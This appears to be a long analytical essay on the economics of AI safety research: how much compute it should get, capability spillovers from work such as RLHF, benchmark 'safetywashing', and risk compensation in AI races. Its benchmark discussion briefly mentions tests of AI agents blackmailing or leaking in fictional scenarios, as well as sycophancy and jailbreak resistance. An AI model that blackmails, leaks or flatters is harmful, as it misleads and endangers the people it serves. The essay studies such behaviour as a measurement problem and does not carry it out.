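The model takes its main inputs from expert judgment. The 75% comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example puts the probability at 40% under a strict safety regime. Gan interprets the drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. The model's estimate of how much researchers learn in a month is therefore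 based on a forecast about regulation, with no experiment to support it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

Changing each judgment shows how much it matters. In the cases below, customers fund a constant safety share of 14.5%, and the underlying dangers of the models stay the same.

| What changes | Safety at 5% | Safety at 14.5% |
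|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Safety research is 50% more productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| Early knowledge loses up to half its effect on later models | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Learning grows with the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| A quarter of the final monthly danger continues after the period | 95.6% | 84.7% |
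| All of it continues | 99.98% | 99.25% |

The productivity of safety research is clearly the most important unknown. Nearly tripling the compute for safety removes about 37% of the total hazard in the baseline, but only about 12% if the research is a quarter as productive. At that lower productivity, the probability of catastrophe is so high with or without the extra compute that the difference is small. Someone who believes safety research works poorly should therefore expect a high risk and little benefit from more of the same research, which is a reason to look for a different kind of research or to hold back capability.

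Whether the danger ends matters almost as much. In the baseline, it ends when AI outperforms top experts, on the theory that such a system, if still under control, can help align its successors. If the danger continues past that point, 18 months of extra safety spending cannot offset the risk in the years that follow.

Two other assumptions make little difference. When Gan varied the share of the hazard that builds up per month from a quarter to three quarters, the best twelve-stage schedule still ended within half a percentage point of 51%. Varying the share of the danger that comes in the second half from 50% to 90% moved the result even less. By contrast, assuming that a year's pause would lower the risk to 30% instead of 40% moved the result to 43%, and assuming 50% moved it to 58%.

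None of these tests shows whether extra safety knowledge lowers risk, because the factor e^(−S) in Gan's model guarantees that it does. The model therefore assumes the argument's first premise and calculates how large the benefit would be, when it would come, and what would have to be given up for it.

### Who gives up the compute

If a company diverts compute from serving customers to safety research, customers get worse service for a while, but frontier capabilities advance on the same dates. The twelve-stage schedule that reaches 51% is therefore a numerical example of adding safety research while capability progress stays the same.

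If the company takes the compute from capability research, the frontier advances more slowly. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the company spends longer exposed to the risks at every level, and customers wait longer for better models. When the safety share starts at 14.8%, moving compute from capability research to safety research lowers the hazard 25% more than moving the same amount from customers. Whether it is also the better choice depends on how much is lost through the delay.

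The delay reduces service most if customers could use more compute than they have. When the takeoff period ends, capability research no longer needs its half of the compute. If customers can use all of that half, their share rises from 45% to 95%, and each month of delay postpones the increase. In that case, taking compute from customers removes more hazard per unit of service lost (0.084) than taking it from capability research (0.062). But if customers can never use more than 45%, finishing early is worth little to them. Taking compute from capability research then removes 0.111 per unit, and safety research should draw on that source as well. The two sources remove the same amount of hazard per unit of service lost when customers can use 63.5% of the compute after the period ends. Gan calls this the funding threshold.

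The threshold is sensitive to how much compute capability research already gets, because taking a percentage point of compute from a large research budget causes less delay than taking it from a small one. If capability research gets more than about 64% of compute, the compute for more safety research should come from capability research, no matter how much compute customers could use. Gan cites accounts from Anthropic's filing to go public, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That 73% includes free users and the company's internal use as well as research, so the research share could be below 64%.

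The threshold also depends on how the modeler chooses to value the lost services. The baseline values services at the square root of their quantity, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the value of extra units falls faster (a fourth root), the threshold rises above 100% and the compute should always come from capability research. If it falls more slowly (a power of three quarters), the compute should come from customers even if they have no use for the freed chips. The threshold also depends on how much customers give up. When they give up 34.5% of their services, it is 106.5%, because they have so little compute left that losing more hurts them.

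When the sacrifice is small, its timing matters more than whether it comes from capability research or from customers. In the baseline, allowing cuts to capability research improves the probability under the best schedule by less than 1 percentage point, while moving the customers' contribution to the early months improves it by almost 7. The source of the sacrifice can change the probability by 8 points or more when the sacrifice is larger or the company uses 65% of its compute for capability research.

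Shifting compute from capability research to safety research can also backfire. Slowing capability research is useful because researchers learn during the extra months, but it also prolongs a dangerous period. If they learn slowly enough, the longer exposure outweighs the benefit of the extra time. This happens when safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, and taking compute from customers then lowers the hazard more than taking it from capability research. If researchers learn nothing, the shift raises the probability of catastrophe, so more safety research can do harm when it delays capabilities.

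### Growth models of existential risk

Economists have also used models of economic growth to study how much society should give up for safety. In these models, consumption takes the place of services to customers.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. In a fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, 1% of GDP is around $300 billion. As a precedent, Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country in effect gave up about 4%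 of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Lower risk would be worth these sums, which are large enough that cost is a weak objection to most safety research. But even the 5% is justified only if the spending lowers risk enough. Jones's answer, like the results on compute, therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured.

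Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology should advance when at least one dangerous technology already exists. In their model, stopping technological progress is unsafe because the danger adds up for as long as the world stays where it is. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) gives two reasons why speeding up all technology together may lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk for a while. The world spends less time at each dangerous level, and people become richer sooner. Richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so risk can first rise and then fall as an economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In a later version (2025), the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

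This is partly an argument against waiting for safety work. As with the monthly hazard in Gan's equation, going slowly means more months of exposure. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity, so safety technology speeds up with everything else. Their result therefore does not show that speeding up AI capability alone would be safe, and it gives no reason to do less safety research. They also allow exceptions for sufficiently extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger. Advocates of slowing down would say that a race to build superintelligence involves both.

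The models also differ on timing. In older growth models, as Gan notes, a society moves resources toward safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to it and survival matters more. Gan's company instead devotes less to safety, relative to serving customers, as time goes on. This is because Gan's model assumes that the regulator values a unit of service equally in every month, that the danger has an end date, and that a larger fleet of chips does not make a given share of safety research more productive. These simplifications may be reasonable for an 18-month sprint, but they would be poor ones for a century.

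### What safety research gets now

Measured figures are rare. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate relies on employees labeling the work as best they could, and one week may not be typical. It also excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of the company's total compute must be smaller. For comparison, Gan's baseline gives safety research about 9% of research compute (5 parts in 55).

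Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things companies could report so that the public can follow AI development. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor those numbers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to go further, with regular disclosures that an independent auditor verifies.

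Without such disclosures, outsiders have to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes one such count, in which a language model sorted the titles of companies' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other work. Titles are weak evidence of how many people or chips a project needed. Companies also publish differently. Google DeepMind keeps an index of papers, while the count for OpenAI and Anthropic relied on posts on their websites, so comparisons between companies are unreliable too.

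OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence and set up a Superalignment team to do the work. Less than a year later the team no longer existed. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised compute, and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips even though the team's total budget never came close to 20%. A later *New Yorker* investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Both accounts rely on what people told reporters, but they agree that OpenAI fell far short of the target.

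A public pledge is weak evidence of the resources safety research receives. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to accept independent audits. According to Gan, the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Applying that to compute in Gan's baseline would raise safety research from 5% to 25% of the company's total. If all of the increase came from compute used to serve customers, and safety's share stayed constant, the model's formulas give a probability of catastrophe of about 46%, down from 75%. The model includes only chips, however, while a research budget also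 pays salaries. Where skilled people are scarcer than chips, a third of the budget would buy less safety research.

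## What if safety research also speeds up capability?

Gan's figures leave out the possibility that safety research helps developers build stronger models sooner. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality, and a large enough one can outweigh the direct benefit of the research.

Safety research can speed up capability by improving the models or by expanding the market for them. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might show engineers why one design learns better than another and help them build a stronger one. Research on honesty has a less direct effect. Businesses hesitate to use a model that confidently states falsehoods, so a method that reduces such errors brings in customers, whose money helps pay for the next generation of models. Several studies have looked at how safety and capability overlap in models, but the best-known dispute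 is mostly about the market effect, which nobody has measured well.

### The dispute over human feedback

Learning from human feedback is the main example, because safety researchers developed much of it and it went into the most successful AI product of its time. A language model without this training continues whatever text it receives, so GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might respond to a question with more questions. To get a model that did what users asked, OpenAI hired about 40 people to write sample answers for the model to imitate and then compare answers it had produced. A second model learned to predict which answers these people would prefer, and OpenAI used its scores to train the first model through reinforcement learning.

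*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and Jiang, 2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Following the user's intentions is a safety goal, but training for it also produced a better product than a model more than 100 times the size.

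On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way to InstructGPT. Critics argue that ChatGPT would have arrived far later without the alignment team's work on InstructGPT. They say ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into the race to build AGI.

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after ChatGPT's release, defends work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, argues that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to train it on people's judgments of its actions. He expected this to fail in hard cases, such as when people can't tell whether an action was good. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they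 had little interest in what would go wrong once it worked. More ambitious proposals, including one in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same techniques.

As for the harm, Christiano thought human feedback mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other people would have developed human feedback once it became commercially important. He also thought that holding it back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make progress more abrupt when they found out what it could do. In a footnote he guessed "wildly" that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

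A critic whom Christiano refers to as Oliver thought the effect was much larger. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he credited human feedback with at least half of that. Eighteen months had passed since GPT-3's release, he argued, and no other capability-focused company had set up the method except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. (The gap was in fact about two and a half years.)

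The two came closer to agreeing once they compared definitions. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race. Both estimates are for the release as a whole, and only part of that effect is due to human feedback.

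The evidence on that point is limited. OpenAI had two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and used reinforcement learning from human feedback only on the later one. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he called economically unviable because it behaved so erratically. He believed Microsoft had trained it without this method, but he was guessing as an outsider.

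Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to a free, convenient chat interface and to a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. OpenAI's staff did not foresee the reaction. According to a *Forbes* report that Willison (2025) recalls, the company nearly didn't release ChatGPT, and its president, Greg Brockman, said none of them had found it really useful. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. This evidence supports Christiano's view that the release mattered, but it is also consistent with human feedback having turned an awkward technology into something people wanted.

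Another objection in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* is that if other people would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano replied that in most of science the main effect of anyone's work is to make things happen sooner, and that this matters. If so, the benefit of his work is that further safety research could start earlier, and the harm is that capability arrived earlier. Both effects are smaller the sooner others would have developed RLHF.

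This dispute about the past is unlikely to be settled, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed from 2022 without InstructGPT. Human feedback has long been a standard part of training, so a researcher who avoids it today does not slow AI progress. Both sides agree that the work sped up AI to some extent, but their estimates of the effect differ by a factor of roughly four to eight. They disagree more deeply about whether individual inventions or broad trends drive investment.

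### Measuring the overlap

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wanted researchers to check for such effects before publishing. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, they advise measuring how much any new safety method improves a safety score and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. A method has a good safety-capabilities ratio if it raises the safety score by much more than a general gain in capability would have. For example, image models with higher accuracy also tend to be better at noticing unusual inputs, but some methods improve this ability with almost no gain in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this one case and did not calculate ratios for the field.

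They also rejected the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers. They argued that many important problems can be studied without doing so, and that other people will supply the stronger models anyway. Christiano holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks a field makes progress by solving the problems its current systems have, and that solving them usually makes those systems more useful.

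Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the authors of a much larger comparison. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety really measure something else. They took 26 models trained to chat or follow instructions, and 27 base models without such training, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
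2. They combined the scores into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that the most capable model is the least safe.

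Some of the results for chat models are:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
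| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding unethical behavior in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore track capability at least as closely as most capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks track capability closely. A company can raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

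Small choices in how a safety test is scored can determine whether its results correlate with capability. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. In language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, but when Ren and colleagues measured the calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.20. They found that arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure were a poor guide to these results, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

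Two studies from 2026 broadly support this, with newer models and more tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The main exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

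Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a popular bias test. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning ability more closely than it followed other measures of bias. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

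Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents using up to 22 models. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, for a total of 40. Correlations from a few dozen models are unstable. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models but disappeared among 18.

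More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues found that models with similar general knowledge differed in safety depending on which company had made them. Such differences would be hard to explain if safety were only a by-product of capability. The companies may have trained their models differently, but the study cannot show that this was the cause.

None of these studies measures a capability externality directly. A high correlation shows that more capable models get better safety scores, whereas an externality is an effect of safety work on capability. The correlations are more useful for choosing problems, because if scaling up will improve a score anyway, safety researchers can work on something else, such as sycophancy or resistance to jailbreaks. To measure an externality, someone would have to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare what the two can do, though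 this would still miss the effect on customers and investors.

### A back-of-envelope estimate

Without direct measurements, safety researchers have fallen back on rough arithmetic. One such calculation multiplies three numbers:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

In the calculation, A is the share of all AI researchers who work on safety, set at 1% to 10%. B is the spillover, or how much a safety researcher advances capability compared with what the same person would achieve by working on capability directly, set at 10%. C is how many months of safety progress would make up for capability arriving one month sooner, set at 10.

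Suppose safety researchers are 10% of the field and work for a month. They produce one month of safety progress and advance capability by 10% × 10%, or 1% of a month (about seven hours). Because lost time counts ten times as much, the harm is 10% of the benefit. If they are only 1% of the field, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

In the two-date model, moving either date by a month changes the wait by a month, so C would be 1. The higher value accounts for the other things people could do with the extra time, such as passing laws, securing computer systems and getting used to AI. The more of this there is, the more a lost month matters. Christiano makes a related point when discussing his own work, saying that little was happening in 2018 that an extra week would have helped.

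The result depends mostly on B, which is also the number that people disagree about most:

| Safety researchers' share (A) | Spillover (B) | Cost of a lost month (C) | Harm as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

A spillover of 100% means that a safety researcher advances capability as much as a capability researcher. At that level, the harm cancels the benefit if safety researchers are a tenth of the field. Some people in the safety community think the spillover from good alignment work is closer to 1,000%, because new ideas about how to direct AI are rarer and more valuable than additional labor. Raising C to 100 would also cancel the benefit. Changing A alone could not reverse the answer, because even if the whole field worked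 on safety, the harm would only equal the benefit.

The harm may be smaller than calculated, because the calculation counts researchers as the only source of AI progress, while faster chips, more money and experience with products also contribute. Avoiding every safety project that speeds up capability would also slow safety research. If 30% of safety topics were off limits, the people who worked on them would move to the remaining ones and get less done there.

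A more serious objection is that the calculation counts the wrong activities. People worried about AI safety helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which produced much of the last decade's capability progress. If C is 10, the harm exceeds the benefit once the safety community accounts for more than a tenth of capability progress, counting everything it does that contributes. If that includes founding companies, the community's share may well be more than a tenth.

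But founding a company is a different decision from choosing a research project. The objection is a strong criticism of the safety community's overall record, and Christiano found the case against safety-minded people training language models stronger than the case against human feedback. It applies much less to a researcher deciding today whether to study jailbreaks or interpretability. AGI was an eccentric interest when these companies began. Now that the largest technology companies are all pursuing it, a new safety researcher is less likely to start another OpenAI.

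The calculation also uses averages, so the field as a whole can be worthwhile even if some projects do harm. A project that produces a tenth of the usual safety progress and ten times the usual spillover has a harm-to-benefit ratio 100 times the average, or 1,000% instead of 10%.

### Can the distinction guide policy?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until powerful AI arrives. Companies quickly use any better way of making a model do what they want to ship products and build tools for their own developers. An obedient model can help its user write code for a more dangerous model, and a truthful one can answer questions about how to build it.

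Critch concludes that no kind of technical research is good in all circumstances, so researchers need to think about who will receive their results and what those people will do with them. He does not conclude that people should stop doing safety research. He thinks a shorter wait can sometimes be safer, for example if computing power would build up during a long delay and could allow a sudden jump once someone worked out how to use it.

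His claim about timelines is plausible for methods that make models more obedient or reliable. It is less plausible for work such as filtering weapons information out of training data, which adds no capability but could still make a company more comfortable releasing a model. More importantly, he claims that safety research shortens timelines, but not by how much. Even if all safety research shortened timelines, it could still do a hundred times more good than harm, which is the low end of the back-of-envelope estimate.

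Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance, accepts that the distinction between alignment and capability is useful to an individual choosing a project, but thinks it is too unclear to organize a whole society's choices. Even safety researchers disagree about which work belongs on which side, and many of them do both. He expects that a political movement to stop capability research and promote alignment research would lead to counterproductive campaigns and corrupt institutions. He also points out that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove that their work had no effect on capability, just as renewable energy researchers wouldn't if they had to avoid emitting any carbon.

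The benchmark studies partly support Ngo. If experts cannot predict from a test's description whether it measures safety, officials will struggle to classify whole research programs. Labels would also become less reliable once money depended on them. Ren and colleagues already see companies presenting capability gains as safety to improve their image, and researchers doing so to win grants. A rule that reserves compute for safety research would have to address this mislabeling, perhaps by requiring developers to publish what they learn.

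However, some cases are clear even though the boundary is not. A law can require working safeguards against a specific danger before a model is released without deciding which researchers count as safety researchers. When Ngo raised his objection, someone replied that advancing capability is needlessly risky unless it brings an outsized benefit to alignment, because only capability does harm by arriving too early. Ngo did not dispute this, but he denied that anyone knows whether alignment or capability is harder to finish.

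### When a good ratio is enough

The safety-capabilities ratio can mislead if people simply try to make it as high as possible. Suppose that a dangerous capability is due in 24 months and its safeguard in 36, and that in each month of the wait there is again a 5% chance of disaster. A funder can pay for one of three research programs:

| Program | Safeguard ready | Capability ready | Wait | Chance of disaster |
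|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 24 | 12 months | 46% |
| Cautious: safety 3 months sooner, capability unchanged | Month 33 | Month 24 | 9 months | 37% |
| Productive: safety 9 months sooner, capability 2 months sooner | Month 27 | Month 22 | 5 months | 23% |
| Leaky: safety 2 months sooner, capability 5 months sooner | Month 34 | Month 19 | 15 months | 54% |

The cautious program has no capability externality, so no program can have a better ratio of months gained to months lost. The productive program still lowers the risk more, because the effect on risk here depends on the months gained minus the months lost. If a lost month does more harm than it does in this example, the funder should multiply the months lost by C before subtracting them. The productive program gains 4.5 months of safety for each month lost to capability, so it is worthwhile if C is below 4.5 and harmful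 if C is 10. A ratio is therefore good only if it exceeds C. In the back-of-envelope estimate, safety research gains between 100 and 1,000 months for each month lost, so it passes this test easily.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a mathematical model. A regulator arranges deals in which AI companies share resources, charges a fee for each deal, and spends the money on alignment research. Part of that money leaks into capability. If the leak is small, the research eventually removes the conditions under which companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. If the leak is above a critical level, extra money cannot fix the problem, because each further deal speeds up capability more than it improves safety. Kapelko proposes measuring the leak with the correlations from *Safetywashing*, but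 those describe how finished models compare, so they are a doubtful guide to where research money ends up.

Even a ratio well above C may leave a gap. The productive program in the table still ends with a five-month gap and a 23% chance of disaster. To close the gap at the same ratio, it would have to bring the safeguard forward by more than 15 months. If the field can't work that fast, somebody has to hold the capability back until the safeguard is ready.

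If developers reliably hold a system back until its safeguard is ready, the ratio matters much less. Even the leaky program would then do some good, because the safeguard would be ready in month 34 instead of month 36. Without such restraint, faster capability progress leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if new models replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, makes the stronger claim that some alignment research has to proceed one step after another, so extra people cannot make up for lost years. If he is right about a particular safeguard, a project with an excellent ratio can still take away time needed to develop it.

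## Can safety research lead developers to take more risk?

Developers delay releasing models when the danger looks too great, and most safety research makes the danger look smaller. A result can therefore be correct, add nothing to capability and still lead to a riskier release. Developers might respond to the extra safety by moving faster, or trust a safeguard that is weaker than they think. Careful companies might adopt burdensome safeguards and lose the lead to reckless ones. A system with nearly the right goals might also do more harm than one with entirely wrong goals.

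### Spending safety on speed

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. But in 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported, in *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, that the rules had not reduced deaths. They saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and nonfatal accidents increased, apparently because drivers felt safer and drove less carefully.

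Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) explains the theory with airbags. Drivers want to arrive quickly and unhurt, and an airbag makes a crash at any given speed less likely to injure them. They can keep the whole gain as safety, use all of it to drive faster, or split it, and some could even end up less safe than before. Theory alone cannot predict which they will choose.

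Most later studies found less compensation than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduces deaths overall, though by much less than the government had estimated. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2024) linked a 5% to 9% fall in deaths among vehicle occupants to laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

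Winston and his co-authors are an exception. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they could not observe how fast anyone drove. Their sample also had only 16 accidents with evident injuries or worse, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

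Racing drivers may be a better comparison for AI companies, because both compete with their peers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes to Formula One cars between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

### Safety breakthroughs in a race

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors built a model of AI competition that gives a similar result. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a hypothetical case. Safety researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The breakthrough let each company build either the same system more safely or a stronger system at the old level of risk, and companies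 that feared losing to a rival chose the stronger system.

Safety research cannot lead companies to take more risk if they are already at the model's performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be there. They cannot trade extra safety for performance, so a breakthrough always reduces their risk. Small improvements are most likely to be wasted on companies that are already fairly careful, because those companies can still gain performance by becoming less careful.

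In this model, the extra risk developers take in response to safety improvements usually reduces the benefit without reversing it. Total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the race is determined by a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), presents a related model of two rival states in which total risk rises more easily. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn. A disaster hurts both states, while losing the race hurts only the loser, by an amount the draft calls enmity.

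In one example, enmity is fairly low (losing is 30% as bad as a disaster) and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, the leader waits, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version, which carries a 5% risk. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk, both states always deploy it. If safety research lowers the most powerful version's risk from 21% to 16%, the overall chance of disaster therefore rises from about 4% to about 17%, according to the draft's formulas. Further safety research does lower the overall chance, but it would still be about 5% even if the most powerful version became as safe as the weaker one.

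This reversal can happen only if a weaker version of the technology is fairly safe and moderately effective, which makes holding back attractive. States must also know the risks and respond to them. When enmity is higher, states are more willing to deploy their most powerful technology whatever the danger, so making it safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it would substantially reduce the risk, or work on the weaker version instead.

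An experiment casts some doubt on whether people respond to risk in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a mock AI race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. Their opponent's last move and their position in the race mattered more, and players who had fallen behind took more risks.

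If developers behave like these players, a modest fall in risk would not make them much more reckless. A large fall might, since the group with a 10% maximum differed more from the other two. The setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a company's board would have to consider lawsuits and regulators.

### Helping the more careful company

Someone worried about reckless AI companies might want to give a more careful rival an advantage by subsidizing its compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this policy. In its model, companies buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a company's chance of winning, and a disaster harms every company. In the model, subsidizing a company that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. The rival cuts back on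 safety to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to make up the difference.

The result depends on what "careful" means and on who can cause a disaster:

- If the careful company is the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, then subsidizing it is better than subsidizing its rival, provided that their beliefs differ enough. If every company can cause a disaster, this no longer holds.
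- If the careful company is the one that considers a disaster more costly, it is often better to subsidize the less careful rival. The rival feels less pressure to cut corners, and the careful company will not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.
- A large enough subsidy to either company makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other can no longer compete and the winner can afford to spend heavily on safety.

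Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model at many settings, so the patterns are not mathematically proven. The model also leaves out companies that value safety for its own sake.

A compute subsidy pays for performance as well as safety, so it is a poor stand-in for safety research. But the same model shows what safety research could change. It measures a company's safety as the odds that it avoids causing a disaster:

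safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

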